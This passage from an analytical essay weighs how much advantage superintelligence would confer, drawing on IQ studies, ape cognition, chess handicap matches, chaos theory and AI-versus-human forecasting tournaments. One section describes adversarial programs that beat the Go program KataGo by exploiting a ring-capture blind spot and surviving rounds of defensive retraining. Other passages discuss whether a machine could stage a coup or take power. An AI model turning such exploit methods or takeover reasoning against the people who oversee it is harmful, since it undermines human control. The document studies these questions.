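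This is probably the best human evidence for the limited-returns view. Reaching the top of a hierarchy depends on much besides test scores, and there are far more able people than top jobs. But the cognitive test covered only reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also have social skills, which include some of what the interviewers rated. A machine with only the abilities tested might make a poor chief executive, but one that also had social skills would have an advantage in the traits that carried almost nine-tenths of the weight.

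### One person's ability and a nation's

Wages don't capture everything that ability produces. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score matters much more for prosperity than a person's own score does for their income. He reasons that able people benefit those around them. They tend to save more, which gives everyone more capital to work with, and they cooperate more readily and vote for better policies. A careful worker is also worth more alongside other careful workers in work where one mistake ruins the product.

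National scores correlate strongly with national income, but much of the correlation could arise because income raises scores, since rich countries have better schools, food and medicine. Many of the national averages also rest on small or unrepresentative samples. And averages can rise too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Terviö mentions that Finnish conscripts' scores kept rising until the army had to reset its scale. The average had gone from 5.05 to 5.87 on the nine-band scale for men born only about thirteen years apart, a rise equivalent to six IQ points.

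If Jones is even partly right, studies of individual wages understate what a large number of very able machines would add to an economy. But the machines wouldn't necessarily gain a decisive advantage, because the benefits Jones describes go to neighbours and colleagues, including ones who contributed nothing, and so would make humans richer too. These benefits would give the machines power over humans only if the machines cooperated with each other and kept the gains to themselves.

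### Humans and chimpanzees

All these comparisons are between people, whose brains are much alike. Proponents of the high-returns view point to the larger gap in ability between humans and other apes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic layout. Yet there are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which survive in the wild where humans let them. Proponents conclude that a fairly modest change to the brain gave humans total dominance over other apes, and that another change of that size might give something else the same dominance over us.

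The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a different explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks individual humans are not especially good at working things out, and that our success comes from know-how that groups have accumulated over many generations. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived partly on a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without knowing all the steps, and both died. They were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, but they had not grown up learning how to prepare it.

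If Henrich is right, a human without culture should not be far ahead of an ape. Studying very young children is about the closest anyone can ethically get to testing that. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same sixteen tasks to about a hundred chimpanzees, thirty orangutans and a hundred children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool, and the social ones included following someone's gaze and copying a solution. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans about 59. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape around 35.

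That fits Henrich's view well. At an age when children are no better than chimpanzees at tasks with objects, they are already twice as good at the skills needed for learning from other people. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and nearly full-grown, while a two-year-old child has most of its mental development still to come. Equal performance with objects at those ages doesn't mean that adult humans' advantage at such tasks comes entirely from culture.

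The tasks may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Monkeys, ravens, chimpanzees and toddlers may understand the physical world equally well, but it seems at least as likely that the physical tasks miss differences between them, much as the Swedish scale can't distinguish an IQ of 127 from one of 160.

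### Whether culture is a rival explanation

The usual reply to Henrich is that the capacity to accumulate culture is itself cognitive. Chimpanzees have had as long as we have to build up know-how, but they have little more than some local ways of cracking nuts and fishing for termites. One way to test this is to raise an ape among humans. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, learned to use a few hundred symbols and followed spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child. That was remarkable, but he never got far beyond that level, whereas a human child raised in the same place would have gone on to learn to read.

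So humans without the right culture starved beside a river, and an ape given a great deal of human culture stayed near the level of a toddler. Human success requires both a human brain and the right culture, so asking how much of it is due to each is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

A simple model shows how a small cognitive difference could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation of a group passes on a fraction *r* of its techniques and invents *c* new ones. The number of techniques then settles at *c* ÷ (1 − *r*). With ten inventions per generation, a group that passes on half its techniques ends up with 20, one that passes on 90 per cent ends up with 100, and one that passes on 99 per cent ends up with 1,000. The last group is no better at inventing than the first and less than twice as good at teaching and copying, but it ends up with fifty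 times as many techniques.

Both sides can use this. It supports the main point of the high-returns view, that a modest mental improvement can lead to an enormous difference in power. But the improvement works by letting a species start accumulating knowledge, and that can't happen twice in the same way. Writing and printing already keep *r* close to 1 for most of what matters, and an AI system trained on human writing starts with the knowledge humans have accumulated. After that, growth depends mainly on *c*, the rate of new discoveries. A machine that made discoveries ten times as fast would add to the stock of knowledge ten times as fast, which is a large gain but not another jump like the one from termite sticks to satellites. Another such jump would require a new way of accumulating knowledge, and the most likely candidate is copying a whole trained mind.

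### Beyond the measured range

The human studies suggest that greater ability still brings advantages within the top 1 per cent. This makes it hard to defend the version of the limited-returns view in which those advantages stop at the level of a clever person.

Still, the studies can't show how far the gains continue, partly because the outcomes they count have upper limits. The share of people with doctorates rose from 30 to 50 per cent between the two SAT cut-offs. If each further step of the same size multiplied the odds by the same 2.33, the share would rise to 70 per cent, then 84, and then more and more slowly towards 100. It would level off because it can't exceed 100 per cent, whatever happened to the quality of people's work. Tenured posts and top jobs are also limited in number, so if everyone became twice as able, there would still be about the same number of chief executives.

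IQ scores also stop being meaningful far above the human range. The modern scale is based on how rare a score is, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so about one person in a billion should reach 190. Too few people are alive to define a score of 250 or to find out what someone with that score could do. The human data could support a forecast that a machine slightly better than the best human scientists would make more discoveries. Forecasts about much more capable machines would have to extrapolate from people whose brains are all roughly the same size and run at the same speed for the same few decades.

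The comparison between humans and chimpanzees covers a large gap in intelligence, but it is a single case, and its result depends on when one looks. A hundred thousand years ago, human brains were already about their present size, but humans were a fairly uncommon animal with fire and some good stone tools. An observer at that time could reasonably have concluded that tripling the size of an ape's brain brings only a modest advantage.

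## What games show about skill against material

Outside games, ability and resources are hard to separate. A successful chief executive has money and staff as well as ability, and nobody can remove the staff to see how much difference they made. This is easy to test in chess, because a strong player can start without a queen, which reduces the player's resources but not their skill.

Chess also has a good measure of skill, the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus your own, then:

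expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The Elo formula uses the difference between two chess players' ratings to predict their average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 70 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.60, rising to 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. A master is rated about 2200, and the best humans are a little above 2800. The formula works only because chess results are mostly transitive, meaning that if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carl, then Ann usually beats Carl.

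### Yudkowsky's parable

In November 2025 Yudkowsky published a parable about a man who can't recognize skill above his own. Mr Humman plays at a small-town chess club and considers himself "top-tier". He thinks players at that level differ only in style. When an International Master visits, Humman puts his own chances of winning at 40 per cent. Tessa, another character, points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for that, against the master's 2400. The master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay, and Humman blames luck. He grants the master only one advantage, speed, which he can see for himself. He then offers to become the master's playing partner and cover the master's weaknesses.

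Humman then argues the same way about superintelligence, saying that humans have language and abstract thought, so they are top-tier too, and nothing could really be cleverer. Tessa answers that people who say intelligence is too complicated to compare would have to conclude that a human is no smarter than a squirrel. They are still arguing when two robots the size of mosquitoes land on their necks and kill them.

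One reader objected in the comments that nobody with any influence reasons like Humman, and that informed people disagree about other things, such as how fast AI could speed up AI research. The objection is right about most of the sceptics. Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some minds are much better than others at some tasks, but question how much the difference matters. Chollet's view is closer to Humman's, but he has arguments for a ceiling near the human level, and the parable doesn't answer them. The parable also assumes that life is like chess between equal armies, where skill decides nearly everything.

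### Rankings and circles

Another reader asked why a chess move couldn't be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones. If so, Ann might beat Bob, Bob might beat Carl, and Carl might beat Ann, as in rock-paper-scissors, and ratings would predict very little.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) found that most games people enjoy combine a ranking of strategies from weak to strong with cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the number of strategies at that strength that form such cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest among middling players and narrows again towards perfect play.

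Researchers created about a thousand computer players for each of several games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. Some looked further ahead than others, and some tried to lose. The researchers played them all against each other and looked for the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average. They set that group aside as the top layer, then repeated the procedure on the rest. The middle layers contained the most players, and programs trained to play the video game StarCraft showed the same pattern.

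They also proved that the circles can be extremely long. A set of Go programs could each use their opening moves to signal an identity number. Each program reads its opponent's number, looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and loses on purpose if the table requires it. Each side can signal about 1,000 binary digits by filling half the board, so there is a circle of at least 2^1000 programs in which each beats the next. People who are trying to win wouldn't play this way, which is partly why ratings work.

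Human games show the pattern too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports it in games from two chess websites, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the Xiangqi games, the circles are most common among players who win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. So differences of style matter most among mid-level players and least among the best, the opposite of what Humman claims.

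However, not every game narrows. In Blotto, two generals secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the circles in Blotto kept growing as play improved. A real struggle for power may resemble Blotto at least as much as it resembles Go, although they treat Blotto as a theorist's invention that nobody plays for fun. A weak player also has a defence in such games. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will score one half on average against any opponent, however intelligent, as long as the opponent can't see the die.

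### Giving away pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat a superhuman one. Titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning with equal material.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and swapping pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), titotal began with 39 points against 30, a 30 per cent advantage. Swapping off the bishops and knights would raise the advantage to 50 per cent, with 27 points against 18. A player normally needs a rating lead of about 380 points to score 90 per cent, so the queen made up for roughly 2,800 rating points.

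Smaller handicaps helped titotal much less. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before titotal drew, and titotal needed about thirty more games to win one. A rook sits in the corner for much of the game, so Stockfish could gain an advantage before titotal's extra rook came into play. titotal lost every game when Stockfish played without a knight.

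The AI safety commentator Robert Miles compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and concluded that there was no point discussing the details. In reply, titotal says that an amateur can win if given an extra queen.

But Stockfish is not very good at playing without its queen. It assumes that the opponent will find strong replies, so it doesn't choose moves to confuse a human. Volunteers have since built programs for this purpose from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. According to a comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained Leela against programs that imitate human play. These versions keep the position complicated and avoid even swaps.

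Chess programs can be very strong even when they start without one of their pieces. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes three matches between the program Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers. Nakamura drew a match of very short games in which Leela had no queen. In blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, he lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

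In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against the chess engine Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25, and nobody else came close to an even score at the slower of the two speeds offered. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endings while still a piece ahead.

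Online results like these may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning get bored and stop, while people who keep losing stay to try again. Many also copy Leela's fast play, which makes them play worse. A match in Jerusalem in November 2025 avoided most of these problems. The players competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Nobody beat it with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent.

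The table gives the level at which a human has about an even chance against Leela. The figures come from Kaufman's estimates or the bots' results.

| Leela gives up | Human's time | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 90 minutes or so | About 2000, a strong club player |
| Rook | 90 minutes or so | About 2400, an International Master |
| Knight | 90 minutes or so | About 2600, a strong grandmaster |
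| Queen | A few minutes | Close to International Master |
| Queen, for the human's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | About 2600 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | About 2900, roughly the best human level |

Time is a resource too. When Leela gives up a rook, the difference between blitz and long games is about 600 rating points, according to the Leela Chess Zero project. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess ever beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. That reader had earlier given up against the version without a queen.

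The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose it again.

As titotal argued, enough extra material always beats skill, but it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. An extra queen was plenty for a player rated 1100 against Stockfish, but even a master might now lose a blitz match with that advantage. The change did not come from a breakthrough in ordinary chess. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that the program's developers expected it to be competitive with blitz players rated around 2400 on the website Lichess when it started without one knight. It later beat such players easily when it started without two.

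### Draws

Chess probably has the same kind of ceiling as noughts and crosses, but a much higher one. Most experts think perfect play leads to a draw, and the strongest programs draw most of their games with each other. The forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) records that the final of a leading computer championship ended 59–41, equivalent to a lead of only about 63 rating points. The program Leela lost the previous six finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each.

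Draws limit how far one player's rating can rise above another's. Suppose a program draws nine games out of ten against a perfect player and loses the tenth. It scores 0.45 per game, which puts its rating only 35 points below the perfect player's. No opponent, however intelligent, could beat it by a wider margin.

But only players good enough to force a draw get this protection. The world's best human chess players lose to machines even with an extra knight, so the ceiling on chess skill is far above them. Handicap games also show differences in skill between players who would draw at ordinary chess. Kaufman expects handicap programs to keep improving much faster than programs can at ordinary chess, because a side that starts a rook down can still benefit greatly from extra skill.

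### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The best evidence from games for the limited-returns view comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

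The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until too late. Strong human players can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to the program's training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead. But the researchers then retrained the attacker, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at that setting, but in only 27 per cent when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions.

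*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that beat KataGo's May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at the higher setting. The team also tried to repair the weakness by training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions a move, and it used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one didn't help either. KataGo's developer notes in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that two of the newer attacks still exploit rings of stones. After more than a year of extra training, a program far better than any professional couldn't reliably defend a ring, which any beginner can learn to do. Versions later than May 2024 may be safer.

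This result conflicts with the spinning top model, as Wang and colleagues note. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, which forms a cycle near what looked like the narrow end of the top. The most likely explanation is that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests. A superintelligence might also have blind spots of this kind, and people might be able to exploit them without matching its general ability.

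People would first have to find such weaknesses, however. The attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. An AI company could do that with its own model, but people facing an unfamiliar machine that adapts could not. The handicap versions of Leela learned similarly, by practising against imitations of human players. Exploiting an opponent's habits is itself a skill, and machines have far more records of human behaviour to practise on than people have of the behaviour of any new machine.

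### Whether real life is a larger game

Believers in high returns to intelligence often say that real life is a much larger game than chess, so it leaves correspondingly more room for skill to improve. One online commenter compares humanity to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules.

A large number of possible choices does not by itself show that skill matters. A lottery with a trillion tickets offers more choices than noughts and crosses, but skill is useless in it. The value of skill depends on how much results improve with better choices. Still, people make many avoidable mistakes in real life, and the studies of gifted children suggest that greater ability continues to help well above the average.

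Real life also has hidden information and luck, which make a single contest less predictable. Suppose a machine has a 60 per cent chance of winning any one contest, about what a 70-point rating lead gives in chess without draws. Over 101 independent contests, it has a 98 per cent chance of winning the majority. A machine with that advantage would get rich trading stocks, where it can make many bets, but a coup would still be risky because everything would depend on one attempt.

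Real conflicts have no fixed rules, which could help either side. A chess player can't invent a new piece or persuade an enemy bishop to defect, and titotal lists secrets, new technology and betrayal among the advantages a more intelligent side would have in a real conflict. But people can also change the rules in their own favour. When Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games of the $300 challenge, Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero reports that the program performed more than 100 points worse at the new speed, although some of that drop came from the humans' growing experience. A superintelligence might be able to refuse such a change or bargain over it, which Leela could not do.

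## Prediction and its limits

A chess program can see further ahead by calculating more, because the rules determine what every move does, but nobody can forecast a war or an election that way. Some of the better arguments for the limited-returns view concern how far ahead anyone can see, however intelligent, and they often conflate three obstacles. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in what you know about the present grow until they make the forecast useless. Where the data contain randomness, even a perfect reasoner with the same information as you could only give odds. And a process may be computationally irreducible, which means there is no faster way to find out how it ends than to go through every step.

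### Chaos

People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. A superintelligence would also have little advantage at a task so hard that even it would do badly. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes some forecasting tasks that hard.

Suppose an error in measuring the present has size δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ. If Δ is the largest error that leaves the forecast useful, the forecast works for a time

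*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors about the weather double every two days, they grow at a rate λ of about 0.35 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely then adds ln(1,000) ÷ 0.35, or about 20 days, to the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

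Assuming that forecast errors grow at a constant rate overstates the benefit of better measurement. Errors in small details, such as where a single thundercloud is forming, can double in hours, so finer measurements leave errors that grow faster. At a constant growth rate, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds about 6.6 days to a forecast. If each one added only half as much time as the one before, a thousandfold improvement would add 11.6 days instead of 20, and no improvement could add more than about 13. The halving is made up for illustration, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has a limit of this general kind. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

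They also use the example of pinball. Suppose the ball travels 6 centimetres between round bumpers, and the radii of the ball and a bumper add up to 3 centimetres. A ball that arrives slightly to one side of where you expected bounces off at a slightly different angle, and by the next bumper the error is about five times as large. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, you could predict the ball's path for only three or four bounces. With an instrument a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, you could predict about twelve. Measuring more finely would hardly help, because the atoms in the ball and the bumpers are themselves jiggling.

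Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding long-run patterns like this, though in some chaotic systems the patterns themselves change unpredictably. They also think chaos probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but it is still not known whether the brain as a whole does.

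### Randomness in the data

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if not. Someone who answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

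Suppose that, given all the available data, an event has a probability *p*, and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*. Over many such events, the forecaster's average score will be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, and only (*q* − *p*)² depends on skill. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21, while one who says 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22. The difference is small and would take a long time to distinguish from luck, but it could be worth a lot of money. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens, a buyer who knows that the chance is 70 per cent makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or about 17 per cent.

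Some forecasting error is irreducible, but only for a given set of data. A campaign manager with private polls faces less of it than a newspaper reader does, and a machine that could read far more than any person, or buy better data, might face less still. Politics is also hard to predict because governments react to each other's moves, so a government that foresees an invasion may take steps that prevent it. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* contrasts this with carrying an umbrella, which doesn't stop the rain.

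### Computational irreducibility

The term "computational irreducibility" comes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. An astronomer can use a formula to work out where the Moon will be in a hundred years without following it day by day. Wolfram studied rows of black and white squares in which a simple rule turns each row into the next. For one of these rules, which he calls Rule 30, nobody has found a way to get the pattern in the millionth row without, in effect, working through the rows before it. The first row can be known exactly and the rule determines every later row, so the difficulty comes from neither measurement error nor chance.

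In his 2026 essay *2023*, Dean Ball imagines a dry planet with mountains that is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, and a superintelligent AI that is asked exactly where the rivers, lakes and oceans will be in fifty years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer before the fifty years had passed, so you would have to wait to find out.

Ball's erosion example is not a very good example of irreducibility. Wolfram's idea limits how many steps a simulation can skip, but it doesn't limit how fast each step can run. A computer might simulate fifty years of erosion in an afternoon if the details it left out didn't matter. An exact answer is hopeless mostly because they do matter. A fallen boulder can divert a stream, and nobody can forecast fifty years of storms. These are problems of missing data and chaos. Ball is careful to rule out a general answer, but one is fairly easy to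 get and would be very useful to someone choosing where to build a city. Water runs downhill, so ordinary mapping software can trace likely river basins from the height of the land.

Ball argues that ecosystems, cells and economies are complex systems whose behaviour nobody can fully work out in advance, so people usually have to learn about them by trying things. He does not base this argument on human brains being special, and he expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade.

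### A prediction about forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think irreducible error leaves little room to improve on people, turned that view into something others could check. In 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident about teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. (They made a similar prediction about persuasion.)

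They admitted that the prediction was not quite precise, because they didn't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. If a machine beat people only by being better calibrated, it would be unclear whether the prediction had failed.

A forecasting contest can show whether machines beat people without showing why. If a machine clearly beat the best human teams, people could not have been at the limit of what can be predicted. We could conclude much less from a tie, because both sides could be far below that limit.

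### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of violent events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower scores are better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that the best models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

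AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked first, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

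The human data in this comparison are weak, however. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made a single round of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by measuring each forecaster against the market's accuracy. The table converts Dominus's August figures for market questions from the benchmark's index back into difficulty-adjusted Brier scores.

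| Forecaster | Brier score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50 per cent | 0.250 |
| The benchmark's own basic models, without the market price | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the market price | 0.102 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown with the question | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best system | 0.055 |

A forecaster who always gave about 76 per cent to the outcome that happened would score 0.060. The basic models had almost no predictive skill without the market price, and when given the price, they still did worse than they would have by repeating it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat the market, and neither result holds after correcting for the number of tests.

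Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are good. The company's *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. It adds that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are hardly geopolitical. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market, partly by relying on market prices, while the superforecasters beat the market.

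### Live tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest in which people and machines answer the same questions about the future in the same weeks, so the machines cannot look up the answers. Many earlier claims of parity came from tests where that was possible. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.108 against superforecasters' 0.111 on questions whose answers were already public when researchers tested it. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of its searches, but some may have leaked through.

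*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring tournament, in which ten professional forecasters faced a team made from the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Both sides answered the same 99 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver and what Americans would pay for petrol in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half without seeing what the professionals had said. This is close to the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, with a team of trained people on one side.

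Metaculus compares the bots with the Pros using a logarithmic score rather than the Brier score. It divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly as though they gave 49 per cent to the actual outcome whenever the Pros gave it 60. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, equivalent to 59.3 per cent against 60. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer tournament, or 59.8 against 60. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, but four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer.

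The spring result also limits how much better than the Pros the bots could have been. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and at the favourable end for the bots, they would have given about 61.4 per cent where the Pros gave 60. That difference might matter to a trader, but most people wouldn't find it meaningful.

AI systems have done better in other tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revisits his argument from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he had changed his mind, partly because AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's unfinished Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that makes one of these systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.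 He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The models available about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" is premature. Machines have caught up with trained people, but as of early December 2026 nobody has shown that they are meaningfully ahead of a good human team, and few of the tournament questions were about elections or wars. The next few tournaments should be more informative than the last few. Machines should stall at about their current level if they are approaching a limit that people had already reached, but they will soon be well ahead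 if they keep improving at anything like the rate of the past year.

### Whether people are near the limit

As with Chollet's ceiling, the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are close to it. One reader of Heninger and Johnson objected that they had conflated whether a limit exists with whether people are near it. A machine that could imitate ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient, but it would plainly be far more capable than we are.

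A forecaster's score alone can't show whether any of the error was reducible. The superforecasters' 0.060 could come from perfect forecasts of events that each had about a 94 per cent chance of going the expected way, or equally from mediocre forecasts of events that a better reasoner could have predicted with near certainty. Only someone who improves on the score can show that some of the error was reducible.

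Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals, so the individuals had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. It adds that Metaculus's Pros use language models too, so the human results in these tournaments may already partly reflect help from AI.

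Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored better than Polymarket, a prediction market, on 16 races the day before the vote, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101. Both scores assumed that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. The market price may therefore have left room for improvement. But about three-quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democrats better odds than the market did and the Democrats won. If one national swing decided all three races, they are closer to one successful forecast than to three.

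The clearest sign that experts are some way from the limit of prediction is that they keep making the same mistake about a subject. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single surprise could be bad luck, but random errors should fall on both sides, and forecasters who were wrong in the same direction every year could have done better by adjusting. Alexander notes that some experts don't agree there is anything to explain.

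### Steering without seeing far ahead

A good pinball player can't predict twelve bounces either. As another of Heninger and Johnson's readers pointed out, the player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. People deal with weather in much the same way, by forecasting it as well as they can and building roofs to protect themselves from it.

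Feedback, which means correcting errors as they arise, can keep a system under control for much longer than anyone could predict it. For example, a pinball machine might let the player nudge the ball precisely after every bounce, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bumper, and the player would correct it before it grew further. The ball could follow the chosen path for a thousand bounces, although the player could never have predicted more than the next three or four.

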